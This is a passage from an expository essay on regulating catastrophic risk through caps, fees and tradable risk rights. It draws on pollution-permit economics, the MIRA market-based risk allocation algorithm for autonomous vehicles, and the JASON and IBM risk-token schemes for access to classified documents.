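| American lives only, less cautious assumptions | $1.6 quadrillion | about $1,600 |
| 8 billion lives at $10 million | $80 quadrillion | $80,000 |
| The same, plus 1,000 times as many future lives | about $80 quintillion | about $80 million |

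In the last row, people who would otherwise be born count as much as people alive now. The best cap shrinks because few projects are worth $80 million per unit of risk. If the future population is large enough, the cap comes close to banning everything that has any chance of causing extinction. Even then, the regulator would have to count how research benefits future people as well as the danger.

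Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on this valuation. Many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed, and acting on it would impose extreme burdens on present citizens. Shulman and Thornley would count future generations only as far as present citizens are willing to pay for them. This would make the cap easier to defend in an election, but that willingness is unstable. In a survey they cite, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23 to 50 percent when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. It reached 77 percent when researchers also asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

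Even leaving aside future generations, the method works best for small caps. The value of a statistical life is estimated from people's choices about risks of around 1 in 10,000, and people demand much more per unit of risk to accept a large chance of death. The usual figures are therefore probably too low for a cap of 3.7 percent, while a cap of 7 in a million is at least within the range that economists have studied.

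### A cap or a fixed fee

If $80,000 is the right value, the regulator could charge a fee of $80,000 per unit instead of setting a cap. The three laboratories would then make the right choices without anyone having to list their projects. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) provides the standard test for choosing between a fee and a cap. With perfect information they give the same result, so the choice matters only because the regulator doesn't know exactly what it costs to comply.

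Let *q* be the amount of safety, measured in units of risk avoided. *B* is the benefit of that safety and *C* its cost. Weitzman's result, for small errors around the target, is

Δ ≈ σ²*B*″/(2*C*″²) + σ²/(2*C*″).

Δ is the expected advantage, in money, of a price over a fixed quantity. *C*″ is the slope of marginal cost, or how much more each further unit of safety costs than the last. *B*″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative if each further unit is worth less than the last. σ² is the variance of the regulator's error in estimating marginal cost. Since Δ has the same sign as *B*″ + *C*″, a price is better when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and a fixed quantity is better when it is flatter.

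Expected harm is the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the loss, so each unit of risk avoided is worth the same $80,000. *B*″ is therefore zero, and the formula reduces to σ²/(2*C*″). This is always positive, so the fee is the better choice.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the regulator expects the last required unit of safety to cost $80,000 and each further unit to cost $10 more than the one before, but the $80,000 estimate is $20,000 too low or too high. If it is too low, laboratories under a cap must still buy 2,000 units that cost more than they are worth. If it is too high, the cap gives them no reason to buy 2,000 more units that would have been worthwhile. Either way the loss is half of 2,000 × $20,000, or $20 million, as the formula gives. Under the fee, laboratories avoid this loss because they stop at the right point in both cases.

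Trade reduces this advantage. When safety costs one laboratory more than expected and another less, the first can buy rights from the second. If a hundred laboratories have independent cost surprises, the variance of their average surprise is a hundredth of a single laboratory's, and the $20 million loss falls to $200,000. Surprises that affect all laboratories at once do not average out.

The result also depends on the regulator measuring probability itself. If the regulator limits the number of laboratories instead, harm can rise steeply when one more project makes an existing one dangerous. Weitzman gives the example of a river that a little more pollution would make unfit for swimming, and recommends fixing the quantity when pollution is close to that level.

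Supporters of a cap can reply that nobody can set the fee because nobody agrees on the value of a catastrophe. This reply has some political force, since a person who values one unit at $600 and another who values it at $80,000 would struggle to agree on a fee, but both might accept a cap of one in a million for their own reasons. Uncertainty about the value is by itself a weak argument for a cap, because a regulator must use the same best guess to set either instrument. Uncertainty about benefits does not appear in Weitzman's formula. A cap also implies a valuation, since whoever sets it decides which projects are worth their risk.

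A more serious reply is that a fee does not guarantee any particular total. In the example, laboratories would run 2,000 extra units of risk whenever safety cost $20,000 more than expected. If the $80,000 valuation is correct, the extra projects bring enough benefit to justify their risk. But if the regulator has set the fee at $600, total risk could become enormous. Under a cap of one in a million, expected harm cannot exceed $80 billion, even at the $80,000 valuation. Weitzman himself suspects that planners who are unsure of the slopes will often prefer quantities, because these are better for avoiding very bad mistakes. However, a very low cap might rule out discoveries that would save many lives.

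A footnote in the same paper gives another argument for a cap. The formula assumes that the regulator's errors about costs and benefits are independent. Suppose that laboratories hurry during a boom, so time spent on safety costs them more and they underestimate their risks. The fee then encourages them to cut back on safety when each reported unit does more harm than the regulator thinks. With flat marginal harm, the cap is better if the covariance between the two errors exceeds half of σ². In the example, that happens if true risks are more than an eighth higher than reported ones whenever safety costs the extra $20,000, with the opposite error in quiet times. An error of that size seems easy to make.

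Some people object to putting certain risks up for sale. The review in Mises Daily treats the $600 trillion figure as proof that Posner's method is absurd. This objection applies to a fee, since a rich enough buyer could purchase any amount of danger. It also applies to tradable contracts, because the seller of a right receives money for letting the buyer endanger everybody else, and most of those people receive nothing. A cap at least limits the danger to a total that people could approve in advance. Anyone who thinks that even a small risk of extinction must never be for sale should also oppose the trade, and support either a ban or budgets that holders cannot transfer.

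A regulator could also sell rights at a fixed fee up to a ceiling. Laboratories would have the flexibility of a fee in normal years, and the ceiling would limit the damage if the fee were far too low. Weitzman mentions two-tiered prices but sets them aside to compare two simple, familiar instruments. The valuations in the table differ by a factor of more than 100,000, so the ceiling seems worth the added complexity.

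National governments would still have to agree on the fee. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) shows that the rule about slopes also holds for separate jurisdictions that react to one another, provided their uncertainties are independent. But each jurisdiction compares only its own marginal benefit with its own marginal cost, so a country could be right to choose a fee rather than a fixed total and still set the fee at $1,600 when the harm to the world is $80,000.

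### Equal shares, past activity or an auction

Once a cap exists, somebody has to receive the first rights. SquirrelInHell's comment proposes equal shares for all living people. This has moral appeal because everyone is exposed to the catastrophe, and people who run no dangerous projects would receive something they could sell. But it is awkward in practice, because a laboratory that wants to run a 10⁻⁹ risk would have to buy the entire shares of a million people, at $80 each if the price equals the $80,000 valuation.

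Pollution regulators have often given allowances to existing polluters, partly to win their support. *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (Hahn and Stavins, 2010) describes how Congress awarded bonus allowances to power companies in Ohio, whose high-sulfur coal made compliance expensive. This secured Senator John Glenn's vote for the 1990 clean air law. For catastrophic risk, allocating allowances by past risk would reward the laboratories that had endangered the world most. It would also require a record of past probabilities of catastrophe, which nobody kept.

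The incentive becomes worse if the regulator keeps updating shares according to recent activity. Hahn and Stavins explain that such a rule subsidizes production, because a firm that produces more receives more allowances later. A laboratory could likewise get a larger future budget by running more dangerous experiments now. A one-time allocation based on activity in years before anyone proposed the scheme would avoid this.

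An auction requires no such history. It raises money that a government can return to the public, and laboratories pay for every unit from the start. But a small laboratory with a valuable project may not be able to borrow enough to bid, and the richest bidders could buy extra rights to keep out competitors. National governments would also have to decide who receives the revenue, much as spacefaring nations had to decide how to divide the Mars budget into national shares.

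### When the starting shares do not matter

*Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (Montgomery, 1972) gave the first rigorous proof that a market can lead to the same final pattern of pollution however the regulator first shares out the allowances. In the earlier example with two firms, the regulator gave each firm 5 allowances. If it had given all 10 to the modern firm, that firm would have sold them to the old one, to which they were worth more. If it had given all 10 to the old firm, no trade would have been necessary. In every case the modern firm makes all the cuts, because it can cut pollution more cheaply. The starting shares do affect which firm ends up richer.

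This independence lets politicians settle the total first and argue about the shares afterwards. Berta notes in *Fondements théoriques des marchés de permis négociables* that the theorem takes the pollution standard as given and shows that the market meets it at least cost. The theorem therefore can't be used to judge whether the total is right.

Montgomery's full result also deals with location. *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits* (Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg, 1983) explains that he analyzed two kinds of license. Pollution licenses limit the concentration at each of several places, and a firm needs licenses for every place its smoke reaches. Trading these licenses leads to the cheapest outcome from any starting allocation. Emission licenses limit how much a firm emits, and Montgomery allowed trades in them only if the trades did not raise pollution anywhere. Under that condition, many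 starting allocations do not lead to the cheapest outcome.

Extinction is the simple case because it affects every place equally, so a unit of risk created in one place can replace a unit created anywhere else. For a smaller disaster, such as a local outbreak, unrestricted trading of risk rights could concentrate all the danger around one city while the total stayed within the cap. The scheme would then need a separate limit for each region, and a laboratory might have to buy rights in several markets.

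Hahn and Stavins list six conditions under which the result of trading can depend on the starting shares: transaction costs, market power, uncertainty about prices, allocations that depend on later behavior, firms that do not minimize costs, and rules that treat firms differently. A constant cost per unit traded usually does not create this dependence, but quantity discounts from brokers do. Market power is a more likely problem for dangerous research, since there may be few buyers and sellers. A large seller can raise the price of rights by holding some back, and a large buyer can keep it low by buying too few.

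Evidence from pollution markets is mixed. In the US program for trading rights to put lead in gasoline, 20 percent of a sample of 87 refineries never traded. Some credits turned out to be invalid, and the costs of checking trading partners reduced the program's cost-effectiveness by an estimated 10 to 20 percent. *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs* (2008) tests independence more directly in Southern California's RECLAIM market, where the regulator had randomly assigned facilities to different allocation cycles. It could not reject the hypothesis that a facility's initial permits had no effect on its emissions. This supports Montgomery but does not prove that there was no effect.

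Risk contracts would probably fit the theorem less well. If everyone received 5 units at $80,000 each, a person's share would be worth $400,000, enough to change how much many people would demand to accept danger. Because of this income effect, the theorem's result for cost-minimizing firms does not carry over to a market of ordinary people. A share of 10⁻¹⁵, worth $80, would hardly matter to most people.

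Rule 3, which charges the seller for the buyer's possible breach, creates a bigger obstacle. A person whose share is 10⁻¹⁵ could never cover that charge, because no buyer is reliable enough to make it that small. If everyone started with an equal share of that size, nobody could sell, and the shares would stay equal unless the scheme relaxed this rule.

### Buying rights in order to retire them

Some people would want rights only to stop others from using them. A charity could buy 1,000 units and cancel them, which would lower the cap by 10⁻⁹ and raise the price for everyone else. Under equal shares, cautious people could refuse to sell. If a tenth of the population did this under the cap of 7.4 in a million, laboratories could use at most about 6.7 in a million. This would not work under a fixed fee without a ceiling, because one person's purchase would not reduce the amount others could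 buy.

People could correct a cap that is too high by buying units and retiring them, but self-interested people would do far too little of this. Retiring one unit lowers the buyer's own chance of death by 10⁻¹², which is worth a thousandth of a cent at $10 million per life, while the other 8 billion people benefit without paying. Altruists could do more. Shulman and Thornley calculate that $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year for protecting the long-term future. At $80,000 per unit, that would be enough to retire about 20,600 units, less than 0.3 percent of the smaller cap. At $600 per unit, it would be enough to retire 37 percent, although the price would rise long before buyers had finished.

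The starting shares can affect the total amount of danger as well as who pays for safety. People often demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to acquire it, which is called the endowment effect. Many citizens may keep rights they are given unused, but few will buy the same rights if laboratories receive them instead. Bergstrom (1973), in *The Use of Markets to Control Pollution*, models a market in which consumers themselves hold and trade a fixed number of pollution tickets, and defines its equilibrium relative to what each person starts with.

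A regulator cannot easily tell whether a buyer is being cautious or trying to block competitors. Hahn and Stavins describe how a dominant firm may buy extra permits to raise its rivals' costs, and a laboratory could do the same while claiming to make the world safer. Permanently canceling purchased rights would at least prevent the laboratory from using or reselling them later. The regulator must also promise not to issue replacements, or a charity that buys rights to reduce risk will have spent its money without reducing it.

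## How a market finds the price of risk

The $80,000 price in the earlier examples came from the value of lives. Under a cap, the price depends on how much risk people want to buy, so it has to be worked out. Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams of MIT developed an algorithm that does this for vehicles on a joint mission, called Market-based Iterative Risk Allocation (MIRA). They described it in a technical report, *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement* (2009), and a conference paper, *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (2010). Wellman (1993), in *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems*, had already proposed dividing resources among many agents by computing the equilibrium of an artificial economy. In MIRA, the resource is a permitted probability of failure.

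### Two aircraft and a forest fire

An unmanned water tanker and an unmanned reconnaissance aircraft are fighting a forest fire. The mission fails if either is lost, and the operator accepts a 0.1 percent chance of failure. Both aircraft work better at low altitude, where a crash is more likely, but the tanker gains much more from flying low. Splitting the allowed risk equally would therefore give the reconnaissance aircraft risk that the tanker could use better.

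Ono and Williams note that an operator could instead attach a penalty to failure, or set a minimum level of performance and minimize the risk. They consider a limit on risk particularly useful for rare, severe outcomes such as loss of life.

In the simulation, the cost of altitude above the fire was 100 times as high for the tanker as for the reconnaissance aircraft. MIRA gave the tanker 99.2 percent of the permitted risk. The tanker used 99.9 percent of its share directly above the fire and flew as high as it could before and after. The total cost was within 0.01 percent of that of a central program that planned both flights together.

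### From a joint limit to a price

Let Fᵢ be the event that agent *i* fails, and let *S* be the highest permitted chance that any agent fails. By Boole's inequality, the agents stay within *S* if each has its own limit Δᵢ and these limits add up to no more than *S*:

P(Fᵢ) ≤ Δᵢ for every agent, and Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ ≤ *S*.

*S* is the cap on total risk, and Δᵢ is agent *i*'s risk budget. Let Jᵢ(Δᵢ) be the lowest cost at which agent *i* can do its job within that budget. For the tanker, this is the cost of the best flight plan whose chance of a crash is at most Δᵢ. A larger budget permits more plans, so it never raises this cost. The problem is to choose budgets that add up to at most *S* and minimize the total cost.

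The standard method for such problems adds the limit to the total cost, multiplied by a number *p* called a Lagrange multiplier:

J₁(Δ₁) + … + Jₙ(Δₙ) + *p*(Δ₁ + … + Δₙ − *S*).

Apart from the constant −*pS*, this expression is a sum of separate terms, Jᵢ(Δᵢ) + *p*Δᵢ, one for each agent. Given *p*, each agent can minimize its own term without knowing anything about the others. It behaves as if it had to pay *p* for each unit of probability, so *p* is the price of risk. The budget Δᵢ that minimizes the term is the agent's demand at that price.

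Each agent buys risk until one more unit would lower its costs by exactly the price, *p*. Because all agents face the same price, at that point moving risk from one agent to another cannot lower the total cost. The price is right when the agents' demands add up to the limit, *S*. If they want less than *S* even when risk is free, the price is zero. If they want more than *S* at every price, no plan can meet the limit.

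This reasoning requires each further unit of risk to be worth no more than the last. Ono and Williams prove that this holds for vehicles with linear dynamics and convex costs when the random disturbances follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Their proof averages the best plans for two different risk budgets. The averaged plan stays within the average of the two budgets, and its cost is at most the average of the two plans' costs. The best plan for that average budget has a cost no higher than the averaged plan's. Demand for risk therefore never rises when its price does.

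### A worked example

Suppose the first agent's cost in dollars is 4/Δ₁, the second's is 1/Δ₂, and *S* is 0.001. An equal split gives each agent 0.0005, so their costs are $8,000 and $2,000, for a total of $10,000.

At a price *p*, the first agent minimizes 4/Δ₁ + *p*Δ₁ and therefore demands 2/√*p*. The second demands 1/√*p*. Their demands add up to 0.001 when 3/√*p* = 0.001, which gives a price of $9 million per unit of probability, or $9 for a one-in-a-million chance of failure. The first agent receives two thirds of the cap and the second one third. Their costs are $6,000 and $3,000, for a total of $9,000.

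The agents could also reach this result by trading. If one unit is now a one-in-a-million chance, each agent starts with 500 units. One more unit would save the first agent about $16, while one fewer would cost the second about $4. The first buys 167 units from the second at $9 each, for about $1,500. After the payment, the first agent's total cost has fallen from $8,000 to $7,500, and the second's from $2,000 to $1,500.

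The operator can also see from the price what the cap costs, because allowing one more unit of risk would lower the agents' total costs by about $9. On a comparison of costs and benefits, the cap is too strict if a failed mission would cost $2 million, since a one-in-a-million chance of failure then has an expected cost of only $2, and too loose if a failed mission would cost $20 million. A $9 million penalty for failure would lead to the same plan as the cap, but an operator would need to know both agents' costs to calculate that penalty in advance.

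### Searching by trial and error

Real vehicles have no simple formula for their demand. Each one has to solve a planning problem to work out how much risk it would buy at a given price. MIRA therefore searches by trial and error, a process that economists call tâtonnement, French for groping:

1. A program acting as auctioneer announces a price.
2. Each agent calculates its demand at that price and reports it.
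3. If total demand exceeds *S*, the auctioneer raises the price, and if it falls short, the auctioneer lowers it.
4. The process repeats until demand and supply match.

The agents never have to reveal their plans or costs.

The simplest rule changes the price in proportion to excess demand. Ono and Williams explain that this rule converges if the steps are small enough, but that a safe step size is very hard to find in advance and the search is slow. In the worked example, the two agents demand 1,500 units at the starting price of $4, but only 1,000 exist. If the auctioneer adds ten cents for each excess unit, the price jumps to $54 and then drops to zero, where both agents want unlimited risk. If it adds a tenth of a cent instead, demand takes about 90 rounds to come within one unit of supply.

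Ono and Williams instead use Brent's method, a standard technique for finding where a continuous curve crosses zero. It starts with one price that is too low and one that is too high. It then estimates the crossing point by fitting a line or a curve through earlier results, and uses the midpoint if the estimate looks unreliable. It doesn't need the slope of the demand curve, which would be hard to obtain. In the worked example, it gets within one unit after six prices.

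| Price tried | Units demanded | Excess over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 1,500 | 500 |
| $16.00 | 750 | −250 |
| $12.00 | 866 | −134 |
| $8.36 | 1,038 | 38 |
| $9.16 | 991 | −9 |
| $9.01 | 999.5 | −0.5 |

Ono and Williams compared both versions of the search with a central program that optimized all the agents' plans at once. They ran each method ten times for each number of agents, with randomly generated constraints.

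| Agents | Central program | Simple price steps | MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9 seconds | 80.6 seconds | 6.4 seconds |
| 4 | 63.8 seconds | 540.5 seconds | 18.1 seconds |
| 8 | 318.5 seconds | 797.8 seconds | 37.5 seconds |

The central program's running time grew 23-fold as the number of agents rose from two to eight, while MIRA's grew only sixfold. MIRA still slowed because every round had to wait for the slowest agent. The timings exclude communication delays, which would matter for vehicles that are far apart.

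The advantage over simple price steps comes from the search method rather than the market. Ono and Williams suspect that nobody had used Brent's method for tâtonnement because it is not a natural model of a real economy. That doesn't matter in a computation, but people who trade risk contracts would not wait for an auctioneer to find the right price before making deals. Some would trade at $4 or $16, and the market might take much longer to settle.

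### What the algorithm takes for granted

MIRA's agents are programs working for one operator, so they take the announced price as given and report their demands truthfully. They also have the probability distribution of the disturbances that could make them crash. If every agent underestimated its chance of failure by half, the market would appear to balance while the true risk was up to twice the cap. Ono and Williams's proof that the market minimizes total cost does not rule out this error.

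Brent's method also requires demand to change continuously with the price. An aircraft can fly slightly lower, but a laboratory usually can't run part of an experiment. Suppose two laboratories each propose an experiment that is worth $6,000 and requires 600 units, under a cap of 1,000 units. Below $10 per unit, both want to go ahead and together need 1,200 units. Above $10, neither does, so no price brings demand to 1,000. The best outcome is for one laboratory to go ahead, but the price cannot determine which one.

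Finally, the conference paper assumes that no constraint links one agent to another. MIRA can limit each aircraft's chance of hitting the ground, but it cannot keep the two aircraft from hitting each other.

*Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) extends the approach to robots that choose among separate routes and must avoid collisions. Earlier planners of this kind deleted every route segment whose risk exceeded a threshold, which is much like banning dangerous actions. The new planner keeps these segments and gives all the robots one shared risk budget. In one version, each robot balances the length of its path against its risk at a common price. In another, the planner moves unused budget to robots that cannot reach their goals without it.

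When two planned paths would lead to a collision, a central search tries forbidding each robot in turn from using the contested place at that time, and plans again. If a robot then has no path within its budget, the planner tries to redistribute the risk. The robots succeeded more often than with the other methods Parimi and Williams tested, and a larger budget let them take shorter paths. However, the budget limits the sum of a trained model's risk estimates, so it guarantees a particular probability of failure only if those estimates are accurate probabilities. The design also gives up some of MIRA's independence, because the central planner needs access to every robot's path. Laboratories whose projects are dangerous in combination would need a similar coordinator.

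### When one trader can move the price

With only two traders, neither has much reason to treat the price as fixed. Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, models a market in which one firm can influence the price and all the others accept it. Applied to the worked example, with the first agent choosing the price and the second responding to it, the model gives these results:

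| First agent's starting units | Its final units | Price per unit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 527 | $4.47 | $9,706 |
| 500 | 614 | $6.69 | $9,107 |
| 667 | 667 | $9.00 | $9,000 |
| 800 | 736 | $14.34 | $9,222 |

If the first agent starts with nothing, it buys fewer units than it would at a fixed price of $9, because each further purchase raises the price of all the others. It pays about $2,350 for 527 units instead of $6,000 for 667. It must spend about $1,590 more on safety, but still ends up about $2,050 better off. The second agent loses about $2,760. If the first agent starts with 800 units, it becomes a seller and holds units back to keep the price high.

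In a thesis containing an earlier version of this model, Hahn (1981) proves that the total cost is lowest only when the powerful firm starts with exactly the number of permits it will use. The cost rises as the firm's starting number moves further above or below that level. Montgomery's theorem that the starting shares do not affect the final pattern therefore does not hold here. The cap still holds in every row of the table, so market power makes safety more expensive but does not allow more risk.

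This result counts against giving everyone an equal share. A large laboratory would start with almost nothing and have to buy nearly all its budget, as in the first row. If it accounted for most of the demand, it could hold down the price that millions of small sellers received.

Market power need not cause a large loss of efficiency. Hahn's thesis simulates a permit market for sulfur emissions in the Los Angeles area and estimates that the largest firm's buying power would cause an efficiency loss of zero to 10 percent. Small changes in the assumed cost of cutting emissions change this estimate considerably.

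A regulator could avoid the problem by giving the powerful firm its efficient share from the start. But to calculate that share, the regulator would need to know the firms' costs, and the market was supposed to remove the need for that information. Chavez and Stranlund (2003) find that this remedy works only in a very special case when they account for enforcement and its costs.

*Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) describes an auction that removes the incentive to understate demand. Each buyer gets back part of the price, so it pays only the cost its purchase imposes on the others. In the worked example, the second agent's costs would be $1,000 if it had the whole cap but are $3,000 when the first agent takes 667 units. The first agent therefore pays $2,000 instead of $6,000. If it understated its demand and got only 527 units, it would pay about $890 less in the auction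 but spend about $1,590 more on safety.

Montero calculated the auction's results for five plants that discharge waste into a Chilean river. Pollution control to reach the required water quality would cost $3.8 million a year under the auction, compared with $11.7 million under a uniform standard. The auction gives bidders a reason to bid honestly, but it provides no check on whether a bidder has honestly estimated its own chance of causing a disaster.

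A market with few traders may also have very little trade. Montero cites a market in water pollution rights on the Fox River in Wisconsin, which appeared to offer large savings but produced only one documented trade. He also reviews a model by Malueg and Yates in which all traders try to influence the price and so trade less than would be efficient, though the shortfall shrinks as more traders join. But two studies of the US sulfur market found no sign of market power, even though four firms had received 43 percent of the permits in its first five years. In dangerous research, however, a laboratory that needs a large budget might have to bargain with a single seller.

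### Risk clearing without trade

A clearinghouse could also assign risky work directly, as Vassiliades (2026) proposes in *From Task Allocation to Risk Clearing* for groups of people, robots and software agents. Each agent lists the tasks it can perform and predicts how they might turn out. For example, a drone might offer to survey a damaged stairwell and estimate a 90 percent chance of success and an 82 percent chance of finishing within six minutes. The clearinghouse might then send the drone first and keep a slower but safer ground robot as a backup.

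The clearinghouse chooses the assignments that maximize

expected usefulness − λ × risk,

added up over all tasks, while respecting deadlines, safety limits and shared resources such as battery capacity. Risk can mean the chance of missing a deadline or the average harm in the worst cases. The clearinghouse also compares predictions with results, so that it can demand larger safety margins from agents that have been overconfident. In a simpler version, agents report no risks at all and the clearinghouse estimates them from past performance.

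The clearinghouse assigns tasks rather than rights, and agents have no budgets to trade, so this is not a market in risk despite the paper's title. The paper reports no experiments, but it proposes testing the system on a simulated disaster response and comparing it with ordinary auctions and central schedulers. Vassiliades recognizes that competing agents may understate the chance of very bad outcomes.

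The number λ has the same place in the formula as the price of risk, but the operator chooses it, so it works more like a fixed fee than a cap. In the worked example, with the price fixed at $9, adding two agents with the same costs as the first two would raise total risk from 1,000 units to 2,000. Under a cap of 1,000 units, the total would stay the same and the price would rise to $36.

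## Risk tokens inside organisations

MIRA's aircraft have only the aims their operator gives them, so a price is enough to coordinate them. Employees have careers and sometimes outside loyalties, so an organization that wants them to share one cap on risk must decide who issues the budget, who estimates the charges and how to reward people for trading well. Researchers have worked out these details most fully for access to secret documents, where each reading carries a small chance of a leak and an agency with thousands of readers must limit the total risk.

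### JASON's token

In a December 2004 report for the Department of Defense, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, called for a new way of protecting secrets. Under the existing system, officials classify each document by the damage its disclosure could do, for example as Secret or Top Secret, and each reader needs a matching clearance. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) describes how users were avoiding these rules. The military treated images from Predator drones in Iraq as unclassified and protected them with improvised procedures, and officials gave documents too low a classification so that they could carry them between meetings. A passage quoted in Reason's *Open-Source National Security* counts police, firefighters and medical first responders among the front-line troops against terrorism, which widens the group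 that might need secret information.

Under JASON's alternative, a country first decides what losses it can tolerate, such as a certain number of secret documents a year or a certain probability that one intelligence source is exposed. None of these limits can be zero, because every operation carries some risk. JASON then advises officials to share more information until risk has been "increased to its tolerable maximum (but no higher)". On this view, leaving risk budget unused does harm, because somebody has gone without useful information. The advice is sound only if the limit is well chosen. If some of the permitted risks bring less benefit than harm, an organization should leave that part of the limit unused.

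JASON also wanted to measure the risk of each transaction instead of labeling documents by the damage they could do. The Washington Times (2004) reported that JASON considered it less risky to show a cleared person a document on a secure screen ("soft access") than to hand them a paper copy ("hard access"). The newspaper also reported an official's response that the existing rules specify only what agencies can classify, not what they must keep secret.

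The unit for these risks was a token, defined as the risk of one day's soft-copy access to one document by an average person with a Secret clearance. The organization charges each reader in tokens and caps its total expected harm by limiting how many it issues. JASON planned three phases, in which the organization would first learn to quantify risk, then limit the risk to any one document, and finally limit expected harm across the whole organization.

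Secrecy News noted that the JASON report did not address how the existing system serves agencies' political and bureaucratic interests, or the obstacles to replacing it. An official who gains influence by controlling information may not want a market that lets other people buy access to it.

### What a token measures

Three IBM researchers developed the token into a full market. Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007), in *Trading in Risk*, set the charge for a transaction by the formula

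Cost = Risk × Damage.

Risk is the chance that the transaction leads to a leak, and damage is the harm the leak would do. If a leak of a document would do $2 million of damage, and reading it once on a screen has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a leak, the expected harm is $20. If each token represents $5 of expected harm, the reader uses four tokens. A paper copy with ten times the chance of a leak requires 40 tokens. JASON's definition refers only to "one document", so the organization has to choose a standard amount of damage before a token can represent a fixed amount of expected harm.

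A token therefore measures expected harm, while a risk contract measures the probability of one particular catastrophe. If the only possible harm is the end of the world, the damage is always the same, so the two units differ only by a constant factor. For smaller harms, the token has an advantage because expected losses add up exactly, even when they have a common cause, so the Russian roulette objection doesn't apply.

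The sum can still be wrong if the damage from one leak depends on another. Two leaks of the same document may do little more damage than one, while two harmless-looking documents may together reveal a secret. Security specialists call the second case the aggregation problem, and it resembles the earlier example of the self-copying machine and its rare fuel.

A small chance of a huge loss can also require as many tokens as a larger chance of a moderate one. A 1-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million both have an expected harm of $1,000, so they require the same number of tokens. An organization that could survive the second loss but not the first would want an additional limit on large losses.

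### How the IBM market works

An employee requesting a document specifies how they want to view it. A program estimates the risk from information such as the employee's past behavior and issues a ticket with a price in tokens. An infinite price amounts to a refusal. Otherwise the employee can pay, ask for a safer form of access at a lower price, or try to buy more tokens from colleagues. Before releasing the document, the database checks that the price has not changed. The system records every trade and every access.

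Under the token system, almost anyone may open almost any file if they have enough tokens, but the organisation has a figure for the total risk it has accepted. A clearance system lets security staff check whether a given person may open a given file, but it doesn't provide that total.

Employees pay for tokens in "corporate dollars", a second currency that has no use outside the organization. This makes the market harder for outsiders to influence and easier for the organization to audit. Employees may run a negative balance, subject to periodic reviews. The tokens are scarce, and each can be used only once. The organization issues new ones from time to time, so the cap on tokens applies to each period rather than over the organization's lifetime.

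Trading takes place in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post offers, as on a stock exchange. Molloy and colleagues also considered a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, whose payment rule is much the same as the one Montero proposed for pollution. They used it only as a benchmark in their simulation and rejected it for practical use because the calculations can become unmanageable, bidders have to reveal confidential information, and groups of bidders can collude.

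Security officers assess the risks and issue the tokens. They have to cover the expected harm from each token, so they sell it only if somebody values it at more than that harm. They stop selling when the total risk reaches the cap, which is the organization's risk tolerance.

Suppose one token represents $20 of expected harm. The first token would bring the organisation $100 of benefit, and each further token brings 10 cents less than the one before. If tokens are sold at $20 without a cap, employees buy 800, because the 800th brings about $20 of benefit. The total benefit then exceeds the expected harm by about $32,000. If the organisation's risk tolerance caps the supply at 500 tokens, the price rises to $50 and the net gain falls to about $27,500. The $4,500 difference is the net gain the other 300 tokens would have brought. If the tolerance is 1,000 tokens, the officers still issue only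 800, because the other 200 would do more harm than good. The design therefore combines a minimum price with a cap on quantity, which corrects JASON's advice to use the whole limit.

Officers can set the minimum price above the expected harm if they distrust their estimates or worry about the aggregation problem. The organization might also insure itself against the harm from tokens beyond its tolerance.

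Some risks, such as hardware failures, software bugs and break-ins by outsiders, do not depend on how many documents people read. Molloy and colleagues subtract the expected harm from these fixed risks when they calculate the organization's profit. If fixed harm comes to $30,000 in the example, the system is worth $2,000 with 800 tokens but loses $2,500 with 500. With the 500-token cap, an organization that could avoid the fixed harm by shutting the system down should do so.

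Under the risk contracts in the 2016 post, the seller pays for the chance that the buyer will break the rules. In the IBM market, the seller pays nothing, and an unreliable buyer instead faces higher prices for documents. The system can also raise prices for anyone who accumulates an unusual number of tokens. Employees can therefore trade with colleagues they know nothing about. But everyone depends on the security officers, whom Molloy and colleagues assume to be honest, rational and trusted.

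### Wages that reward good trades

The market serves the organisation only if employees want tokens for work that benefits it. An employer can arrange this through pay, but strangers trading risk contracts could not. Molloy and colleagues adapted rules from earlier work on teams and internal markets.

An employee's market profit is the benefit of the work their tokens made possible, plus what they received for tokens they sold, minus what they paid for tokens they bought. Someone who spends $5,000 on tokens and uses them to produce work worth $9,000 makes a profit of $4,000. If the employer adds 10 percent of this profit to their base salary, the bonus is $400. An employee whose work would gain little from the tokens makes more profit by selling them.

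Such a bonus does not stop an employee from profiting at a colleague's expense. Suppose an employee can exploit a shortage of tokens to gain $1,000 while one colleague loses $3,000. The employee's peer group has three other members, and every bonus rate is 10 percent. The effect on the employee's pay depends on the wage formula:

| Type of wage | Formula | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | *Y* | $0 |
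| Market | *Y* + απ | +$100 |
| Cooperative | *Y* + β × (sum of everyone's profits) | −$200 |
| Relative to peers | *Y* + γ × (π − average profit of the peers) | +$200 |

The cooperative wage discourages the employee from hurting the colleague. Employees could also agree to fix prices. Molloy et al. recommend the relative wage to counter this, because each employee then gains by outdoing the others. But the relative wage also doubles the reward for the harmful trade that the cooperative wage discourages.

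The cooperative wage also becomes a weak incentive in a large organization. If an organization with 1,000 employees spends at most 10 percent of its profits on bonuses, it can pay each employee at most 1/10,000 of its profits. An employee who makes the organization $1,000 richer then receives 10 cents, which an outside bribe would easily exceed.

A fifth formula penalizes wrong predictions. Each employee states an expected profit, π̃, in advance and receives

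*Y* + απ − κ(π − π̃)².

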